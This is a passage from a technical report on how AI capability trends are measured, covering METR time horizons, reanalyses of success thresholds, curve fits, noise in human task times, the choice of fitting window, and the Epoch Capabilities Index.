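On some benchmarks a horizon has no useful meaning. Video-MME consists of questions about videos, and METR tried using the length of the video as the length of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that gradual decline suggests a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, though the model could not do 17-hour tasks. Video length is a poor measure of task length because a question about a long video often takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video, and a person can skip through the video.

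On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and whether o1 could do it.

The remaining benchmarks agree, which is encouraging, but they are not a random sample of human work. People tend to build benchmarks that are cheap to run and easy to score, and developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning. METR also suspects that researchers choose fields where they expect progress soon, which would bias the sample towards fast trends. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

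Keeping tasks private doesn't remove this bias. A developer who has never seen METR's private tasks can still train a model on thousands of similar ones, and the model's horizon will then grow faster than its ability to do work that nobody can score automatically.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks also require less context than ordinary jobs. They are self-contained, with precise instructions and a clear test of success, whereas an employee's work depends on earlier conversations, knowledge of the project and other people's preferences. METR acknowledges this difference and advises interpreting an eight-hour horizon as eight hours of work for a new hire or outside contractor, not for an experienced employee. In its 2025 paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their success rates were substantially lower when people judged the result as a whole than when it was scored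 automatically.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the difference is enormous. He compares projections of METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The most capable models in September 2026 had a projected horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine.

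The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare like with like. But even these rely on Naam's conversion of Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons, not on horizons that METR measured, so any error in the conversion becomes part of the gap.

Differences in how people measure human time could explain much of the rest. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of its own staff and METR's reflect the speed of outside contractors, adjusting for the five- to 18-fold difference METR found on its own software issues would reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and seven-fold.

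An 80% threshold is also harder to meet on real work, because some of it may be impossible. Naam discusses this objection too. Suppose a sixth of the tasks that employees give a model are impossible with the information supplied. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must then succeed on 96% of the possible ones. With β = 0.8 in METR's success curve, this makes the model's 80% horizon about nine times shorter.

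*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. The test shows that tidy benchmarks overstate the level of ability, but because it was run at only one date, it can't show whether they also overstate the rate of improvement.

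METR said in 2025 that it did not know whether AI performance on benchmarks and on real tasks differed by a constant factor or improved at different rates. The contractors' slowness and a fixed share of impossible tasks would both be constant factors, which would not change the doubling time. Naam's more serious challenge to the trend is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected. But at 131 days per doubling, METR's trend would predict less than one doubling in those four months, and a modest change in the kind of work staff gave their models could hide that much growth.

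## Success thresholds, fitted curves and human times: three reanalyses of METR's data

The time horizons analysts get from the same METR runs depend on the success threshold, the curve they fit and how they handle the human times. Three reanalyses published in 2026 varied these choices, and some horizons changed by a factor of two. The doubling time changed much less, because most of the alternatives shifted the horizons of old and new models by similar amounts.

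### When the 50% and 80% trends are parallel

On the log2 scale of the trend line, METR's horizon formula puts a model's 80% horizon 2/β doublings below its 50% horizon h, where β is the steepness of its success curve. The two doubling times are therefore related by

1/T80 = 1/T50 − d(2/β)/dt

where t is release date. The trends are parallel only if β stays constant from older to newer models. If newer models have flatter curves, 2/β grows and the 80% horizon doubles more slowly than the 50% horizon.

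Until early 2025, β hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times at 50% and 80% success, which implies that the gap between the two trend lines shrank by only about 0.03 doublings a year. More recent models seem not to follow this pattern. The table combines the horizons tdo reported for o3 and GPT-5 with those METR calculated for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) | Ratio | Gap in doublings |
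|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 | 20 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 25 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 | About 70 | 10 | 3.4 |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled every 2.5 months at 50% success and every 4.0 months at 80%. METR changed its task suite between the two measurements, which may account for some of the difference. Much of the widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons probably comes from the curve fit and from errors in the human times. Any widening that remains would mean that models' ability to do longer tasks is improving faster than their reliability.

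*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* found no such lag after refitting the data with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises with task length. Across 18 frontier models, the 80% horizon doubled about every 111 to 121 days, slightly faster than METR's 131 days for the 50% horizon.

#### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

Some work is worth handing over only to a system that succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 99% horizon would be useful. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, while its whole suite has 228. Even with 300 tasks and one run on each, a model with a 99% success rate would fail about three tasks, compared with about six for a model with a 98% rate.

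The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of a broken scorer or unclear instructions, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the 50% and 80% trends because those two are so similar, but a drift in β too small to notice at 80% could matter at 99%. The 99% horizon is log2(99)/β, or 6.6/β, doublings below the 50% horizon, so any drift in β changes the 99% trend 3.3 times as much as it changes the 80% trend.

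#### Using human reliability as the threshold

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used human reliability as the success threshold instead of a fixed percentage. It defined a model's horizon as the task length up to which the model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The formula for the success curve shows how the threshold can have such a large slope effect. Suppose the human success curve has a 50% horizon H and a slope β_H, smaller than the model's slope β. The two curves cross at a task length t* given by

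log t* = (β log h − β_H log H)/(β − β_H)

If the slopes are constant, each doubling of h adds β/(β − β_H) doublings to t*. If the human curve were 72% as steep as the model's, the human-relative horizon would grow 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, as it did here. If β also falls towards β_H, the denominator approaches zero and t* can become arbitrarily large. On LessWrong, the post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 840,000 years. The post argues that the human-relative trend is hyperbolic, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date.

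The result depends heavily on how often people failed the longest tasks. METR warns that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to task difficulty, and its pay scheme gave some of them a reason to quit early. If they had persisted, the human curve would have been flatter and the human-relative horizon would have grown more slowly. METR's fixed thresholds avoid this problem because they don't use the human success rate.

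### METR's March 2026 note on curve fitting

METR examined its own statistical choices in March 2026, after finding the mistake in its regularization. It fits a success curve by finding the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Until 3 March, its software also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which pulled every β towards zero and so made every curve too flat.

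A curve that is too flat makes the 50% horizon too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the fit depends mainly on tasks that the model usually solves. A flatter curve through those high success rates reaches 50% at a longer task length. The reverse happens for a weak model, because most of the tasks are longer than its horizon. The mistake therefore made the 50% trend slightly too steep, with recent horizons up to 25% too long. It also shortened 80% horizons for all models, especially early ones.

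#### How failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

The corrected logistic curve still predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. On METR's original suite, the average model had a slope (β) of about 0.87. With that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon should fail a one-minute task about once in 300 attempts. With Opus 4.6's fitted slope of 0.59, it should fail about once in 50.

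A few unexpected failures can flatten the curve because the fitting method heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the model solves 90% of them. The curve's average penalty on those tasks is then as large as if it had predicted 50% for each one. A flatter curve reduces this penalty, but it also lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

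METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test. Opus 4.6 was the closest to the upper end of the suite, where there were too few long tasks to constrain the fitted curve.

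#### Other curves

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One gave all models the same slope. Another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or gave less weight to confident but wrong predictions. METR also tried methods that assume no particular formula, such as LOESS, which smooths the observed success rates using tasks of similar length.

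For Opus 4.6, the horizon estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and two at 80%. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Estimates for older models generally changed less.

To compare the methods, METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the model's results on the missing family. The logistic curve with one shared slope predicted best by both of METR's measures of error, so estimating a separate slope for each model evidently added more noise than information.

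A shared slope β reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4 hours and raises its 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 96 minutes. It also makes the 50% and 80% trends parallel by construction, with every 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% one. The cross-validation supports the shared slope as a working assumption, but a fit that gives every model the same β can't show whether β is changing over time.

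Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues for a much larger correction, concluding that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss fitted a Bayesian item response model, which allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. METR's LOESS fit gives reason to doubt this conclusion, because it assumes nothing about how difficulty varies and still puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 67 minutes, almost the same as the logistic curve does. If an 80% horizon means the length at which a model succeeds in 80% of runs, averaged over tasks, a tenfold error should have shown up in the LOESS fit.

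Even a tenfold error would shift the trend without changing its slope if it applied equally to all models. It would delay each 80% milestone by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at four months per doubling. Moss also found that four trend shapes fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different predictions, which matters more for long-range forecasts.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

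All of METR's logistic fits assume that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they fitted the curve

log(odds of success) = α − βf(log2 t)

Here α is the model's ability, t is again the human time for the task, and all models share β. The function f, which converts human time into difficulty, is a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces). It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it cannot fall as tasks get longer.

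The researchers also built a fuller version that gives each task its own difficulty and allows repeated runs to resemble each other. Repeated runs are very similar. In 83% of model-task pairs, the model either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

In both versions, f was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian compared both versions with the shared-slope logistic curve on task families left out of the fit, and both did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual models the difference could have been due to chance. For the strongest models, the three curves were almost the same.

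#### What this does to apparent acceleration

A model's horizon is the task length h at which α = βf(log2 h), so a given gain in ability lengthens the horizon most where f is flattest. Suppose ability rises at a constant rate, horizons normally double every five months, and f is a fifth as steep between two and 30 minutes as elsewhere. Going from two minutes to 30 takes 3.9 doublings, which would normally require about 20 months but here would take about four. A chart of these horizons would show rapid progress followed by a slowdown, even though the models had improved steadily.

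METR's chart mostly avoids this distortion because its logistic curve runs straight through the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons, on a log scale, match a rescaled version of their ability estimates almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons less closely. For the GPT-4 era, METR's chart is therefore a better guide to models' general ability on the suite than to the length of task they could do.

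The flat stretch can't explain the faster growth since 2023, because the ability estimates follow nearly the same path as METR's horizons. But a forecaster who takes the horizons literally as human time should be wary of a trend line that starts in the flat stretch. On METR's current suite, GPT-4 0314 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, which gives a doubling time of about 5.0 months. If GPT-4's horizon is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time could be anywhere from 4.3 to 5.9 months.

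The difficulty curve could have another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, among longer tasks. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its data can't show how difficulty rises beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks were about equally hard for AI, horizons would rise quickly through that range. If month-long tasks were much harder than their length suggests, horizons would stall. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting estimated difficulty against human time whenever someone extends the suite, because a straight-line fit would hide either pattern.

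### Errors in the human times

METR's fits also treat the human time for each task as exact. To gauge the errors, METR compared the times of different people who completed the same task. It estimated that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of the task's true length. When researchers guessed a task's length before anyone had completed it, 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four.

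Averaging reduces the error. METR's noise model implies that, with four successful attempts per task, 80% of task lengths would be within a factor of about 1.65. But most of the longest tasks have no successful attempts to average.

Random errors in task lengths tend to bias the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions. METR overestimated the length of a disproportionate share of the tasks with the longest recorded times, so models that solve them get 50% horizons that are too long. The 80% horizon tends to be too short because it is sensitive to long tasks that METR recorded as short. A model may fail such a task because it really takes several hours, but this counts in the fit as a failure on an easy task.

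#### Correcting for noise with SIMEX

METR estimated the size of these biases with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added random errors to the task lengths, refitted the success curves and recorded how the horizons changed, repeating this 200 times at each of several noise levels. It then extrapolated the relationship between noise and horizon back past the original data to estimate the horizon with no noise in the task lengths.

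The table shows the results for Opus 4.6 with four of the curves. The uncorrected values are calculated from the percentage changes that METR published. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and allows the risk of failure to change as a task goes on.

| Success curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, uncorrected | 80% horizon, corrected | 50% ÷ 80%, uncorrected | 50% ÷ 80%, corrected |
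|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes | 10 | 6.0 |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes | 9.9 | 5.5 |

After the correction, the four 50% horizons are within about 15% of one another. The shared slope and SIMEX seem to remove much of the same distortion, so applying both reductions in full to the 12-hour figure would be a mistake.

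The ratio between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons also falls to between five and six, close to the ratios for o3 and GPT-5. With the corrected logistic values for Opus 4.6 and the original values for GPT-5, the doubling time between the two models is 3.4 months at 50% and 3.7 months at 80%, compared with 2.5 and 4.0 months before the correction. This narrower gap removes most of the evidence that reliability was falling behind.

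The correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. METR estimates that correcting for noise would lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. As a simpler check, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some remained above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't explain all of the recent growth.

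Noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so the bias changes the trend's slope. With METR's usual curve, the SIMEX estimate for Opus 4.6 is a 36% reduction, or 0.64 doublings. Correcting an error of this size in the newest models changes a short trend far more than a long one. It would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 142 if the bias had built up steadily over three years of releases, and to 170 if it had built up in a single year.

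#### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation, from task lengths to horizons to doubling times. This included the uncertainty from tasks that only a few people had completed and from tasks whose length METR had guessed. The reanalysis also used the failed attempts that METR discards.

The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider, a small increase given how large the errors in individual tasks are, but the intervals were already wide because of the limited number of tasks. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had expected an increase, since a failed five-hour attempt is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours.

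An increase of that size barely affects the trend. Even if the 28% applied to the oldest model and the 47% to the newest, the difference would be only 0.2 doublings. Over three years, that would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to about 128. This is consistent with ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Other conventions also change only the level if they affect every task length equally. Using the arithmetic mean of successful times instead of METR's geometric mean would make task lengths about 25% longer on average. Task lengths would be shorter if METR timed engineers at leading AI companies instead of its contractors.

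### Errors that grow with task length

An error that depends on task length doesn't cancel. Suppose the recorded time for a task is c × t^a, where t is its true length and c and a are constants. A model whose true horizon is h then has a recorded horizon of c × h^a, and

log2(recorded horizon) = log2 c + a log2 h

The constant c only moves the trend line up or down. The exponent a multiplies its slope, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by a. If METR overestimates human times by a larger factor for long tasks than for short ones, a is greater than one and progress looks faster than it is. If it underestimates them by a larger factor for long tasks, a is less than one and progress looks slower than it is.

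Errors in the human times distort the doubling time less when the trend covers a wider range of horizons. Suppose METR's times for the longest tasks are twice as long as they should be, while those for the shortest are correct. One of the measured doublings is then spurious. METR pointed out that its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so removing one would lengthen the doubling time by only about 8%.

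Recent trends cover a much narrower range. On METR's current suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. If METR had overestimated the lengths of tasks near Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of two, relative to those near one hour, the true doubling time would be 193 days. If it had underestimated them by the same factor, the doubling time would be 80 days. METR's Tom Cunningham raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because the lengths of most of the longer tasks were estimated rather than measured by timing people.

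METR knows of errors that bias its estimates of task length in both directions. Random noise makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, while discarding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter. Nobody knows which effect is larger on the tasks that matter most for recent models.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people did the harder tasks. If they did, METR's time estimates for long tasks would be too short. A task that took an exceptionally fast engineer four hours might take a typical contractor eight, while METR's times for easy tasks would already reflect typical contractors. METR would then underestimate the horizons of recent models relative to those of older models, and the true trend would be steeper than the one it reports.

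If this bias were as large as the usual spread between people, a factor of 2.3, and affected the newest models fully but models from three years earlier not at all, it would hide 1.2 doublings. The true doubling time would then be about 115 days when the measured one was 131.

ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. If METR recorded who attempted each task, and enough people worked on both short and long tasks, a researcher could compare each person's times with others' on the same tasks. That comparison would show whether METR's fastest people did mostly long tasks and how much the recorded lengths need correcting.

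## Fitting window: which models and dates are put on the line

The start year of the fitted line affects METR's doubling time far more than ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times did. On the TH1.1 suite, horizons double every 196 days if the line starts in 2019 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024.

| Line starts in | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 | One-month horizon reached |
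|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The last column extends each TH1.1 trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to one working month (167 hours). The trend starting in 2019 still uses TH1 horizons for the earliest models.

If horizons had always grown at one rate, all three start dates would give the same doubling time, apart from noise. METR's confidence interval for the line starting in 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both of the other estimates. The interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of models.

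GPT-4's horizon barely changed in 2023, from 3.5 minutes for the March version to 3.6 minutes for the November version. A line fitted from 2024 onward leaves out this plateau and starts just as growth picks up. There may be good reasons to start there, but anyone who picks a start date after looking at the chart is likely to pick the beginning of a fast stretch.

### AISI's successive cyber estimates

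AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons kept falling as new models came out, although the token cap stayed at 2.5 million. The estimate was eight months in November 2025, at both 50% and 80% success, and 4.7 months in February 2026, at 80%. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In July, it reanalysed the data using only models from the past year and a different fit, and estimated 67 to 91 days at the same cap.

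The February line starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. If the November line started earlier, part of the drop from eight months to 4.7 months came from leaving out older models.

AISI also refitted the line from before Mythos Preview, leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend. But this check doesn't measure how much new models might change the line, which forecasters also need to know. The estimate from three months earlier was eight months, far outside this range.

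Including Mythos Preview hardly changed the trend in METR's data. AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since o1-preview, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included.

### How much one added model can change

METR counted four models released between April and 19 November 2025 as state of the art. On TH1, their horizons were 94 minutes for o3, 109 for Grok 4, 138 for GPT-5 and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A least-squares line through the four gives a doubling time of 238 days. Five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes. Adding it to the fit cuts the doubling time to 164 days.

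The size of the change depends on how far the new model is from the line and how widely the release dates are spread. If the line has n models, and a new one lands r doublings above it and d days after their average release date, the slope rises by

n/(n + 1) × r × d / S

S is the sum of the squared distances, in days, between each of the n + 1 release dates and their average. The line through the first four models predicts 177 minutes for Opus 4.5, so r is 0.71. With d = 118 and S = 35,300, adding Opus 4.5 raises the slope from 0.0042 to 0.0061 doublings a day.

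The same deviation would barely change a trend fitted over a longer window. For METR's 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, d is about six times as large but S is about 220 times as large, so a model 0.71 doublings above the line would shorten a 196-day doubling time by only about two days.

A short window therefore reveals a real change of pace sooner, but it also makes noise easier to mistake for one. If models are released at regular intervals and scatter equally around the line, halving the window makes the slope's standard error about 2.8 times as large.

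### Only record-setting models

METR and AISI fit their lines only to models that were the most capable at release. That was 17 of METR's 33 models on TH1 and 11 of 14 on TH1.1. The rule excludes small, cheap models, which would lower the line whenever developers released more of them.

The rule counts any higher estimate as a new record, however small the margin. Grok 4's 109 minutes beat o3's 94, but their confidence intervals overlapped heavily, at 48 to 235 minutes and 48 to 165. A model measured too high by chance can go onto the line and then keep off a later model that is slightly better. Records therefore tend to be too high. Errors of the same size every year would mostly raise the level of the trend, but the errors have grown as models approached the top of METR's suite. The upper end of the interval was about twice the estimate for GPT-4 and 5.5 times the estimate for Opus 4.6,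 so the rule probably makes the recent trend somewhat too steep.

A faster pace of releases can have a similar effect, since more models mean more chances of a lucky record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for this by analysing its data in four ways. One used only record-setters, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two converted the records into daily values. All four led to the same broad conclusions.

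Some models are never measured, and METR warns that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In its last update of the TH1.1 chart, in May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as missing. GPT-5.5's absence is notable because it was one of the two models that broke AISI's cyber trend. Other models are added late. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added it in February. It still plots late additions at their release dates, so the delay affects only lines fitted before they appear.

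The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR adds models mainly when it expects them to advance the frontier. It argues that, with a logistic success curve, solving one more task is then almost enough to keep a new model on the exponential trend. METR does select models this way, but a model that doesn't set a record would be left out of the trend fit anyway. Measured progress also plateaued in 2023, so METR's method does not guarantee steady exponential growth.

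### One line, a broken line or a curve

METR fits a single exponential. Its 2025 paper found that an exponential fit the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve, but the data ended in March 2025, before most of the models that suggest a speed-up were released.

A line with a break has extra parameters, so it always fits past data at least as well as a straight one. Comparing how well the two predict later models is a fairer test. Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 with eight types of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, and judged each curve mainly by its errors over the next six months.

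On three of the four measures, including METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several gradually steepening curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on these conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

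Searching for the best break date is also a problem, because some date will always look best, even in noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied such a search to a combined capability index and found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That was just short of the twofold speed-up it had set as its threshold.

A break can also appear in one measure and not in another taken from the same runs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design machine learning experiments and interpret the results. One measure was how much less computing time a model needed than a human expert to reach the same score. Among frontier models, this advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0) afterwards. The other measure, the model's final score relative to the expert's regardless of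 how much computing it used, doubled every 14.6 months with no break.

The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem usually slows over time. If an expert's score rises only slightly during the last 20 hours of a 40-hour run, a model that finishes with a slightly higher score may need only half the computing time to pass the expert's final score. A break in only one measure is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than a break in both would be.

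### Did progress speed up?

The shorter doubling times could mean that models began to improve faster, or that recent windows happen to contain a one-off jump. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of faster improvement, because developers used it far more heavily once they began training reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months, so its test cannot separate their effects. The speed-up appeared in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to work that computers can't check automatically.

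A one-off jump can look much like faster growth. Suppose horizons double every seven months, except for a single fourfold jump, or two doublings, in the middle of a two-year window. With evenly spaced releases, a midpoint jump of J doublings adds 1.5 × J/L to the fitted slope, where L is the length of the window. This jump adds 1.5 × 2/24, or 0.125 doublings a month, so the apparent doubling time falls from seven months to 3.7.

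A line that starts after the jump should return to the old pace. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 320 for Opus 4.5, which is one doubling every 158 days. Extending the line to Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 115 days with all of METR's tasks, or about 161 with only the private ones. All three figures fall between the 89 days since 2024 and the 196 days since 2019, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. But an error in a single model's horizon can greatly change the slope of such a short line. If o3's true horizon were at the low or high end of its confidence interval, the 158 days would become 105 or 331.

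#### The argument for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, went further and argued that growth might soon level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's 15 record-setting models and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The curve's typical error was about five minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. However, they measured errors in minutes, so the newest models almost entirely determined the fit, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

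An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The record in June 2025 was around 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of under four hours. METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same suite seven weeks before the paper's date. That measurement was too imprecise to refute the curve on its own, but Opus 4.6 followed with a horizon of 7 to 12 hours on the newer suite.

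Ge and colleagues also make a subtler argument that doesn't depend on that ceiling. They model a horizon as the product of a model's basic ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own S-shaped curve. A new technology can then sustain overall growth as an older one levels off, but exponential growth ends when the breakthroughs stop. In their fit, basic ability improves fastest in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are and were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

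#### What later models showed

The best test of a trend is how well it predicts models that nobody had measured when it was published. METR's 2025 paper reported a seven-month doubling time and a possible speed-up to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR noted that horizons had risen about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. Doubling every seven months would have produced a 2.4-fold rise over that period, and doubling every four months a 4.8-fold rise, so the trend fitted to the shorter window gave the better forecast.

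The next model, Opus 4.6, was less informative because the confidence interval for its horizon contained the predictions of all three TH1.1 trends. Extending the trends from Opus 4.5's horizon over the 73 days between the releases gave 6.9, 7.8 and 9.4 hours, and METR measured 12 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Stronger evidence of a speed-up came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison period falls after the break of early 2024, so this would be a second acceleration.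 METR thought AI's own contribution to AI research probably accounted for most of it.

The estimated trend also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

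## Saturated benchmarks joined into one index: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks separate frontier models for only a year or two before the best models solve nearly every question, so measuring a longer trend requires joining benchmarks that saturate at different times. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's version to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubled rate of improvement, so the choices behind the index now affect a safety decision.

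### Why scores bend near the ceiling

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so its growth slows near that limit even if the model keeps improving steadily. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly grow 7.4-fold every year. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds, then rise by 2 each year. A model that starts at 50% reaches 88% after one year, 98% after two and 99.8% after three, so its yearly gain falls from 38 points to 10 and then to less than two. Near the bottom of the scale, the same steps take the score from 2% to 12% to 50%, which looks like acceleration.

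Plotting log-odds instead of scores straightens the line, but it makes results near the ceiling very sensitive to faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of a benchmark's questions, a nearly perfect model might score 94%, which gives log-odds of 2.8. Rescaling the score so that 95% counts as perfect raises the log-odds to 4.5. That difference is almost as large as the one between scores of 50% and 88%.

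### How the index joins benchmarks

The ECI gives every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. It assumes that

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of capability. The index uses this two-parameter curve from item response theory, but applies it to whole-benchmark scores because results on individual questions are often unavailable.

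Four imaginary models show how the joining works. Benchmark 1 is old and easy, and benchmark 2 is newer and harder.

| Model | Score on benchmark 1 | Score on benchmark 2 | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
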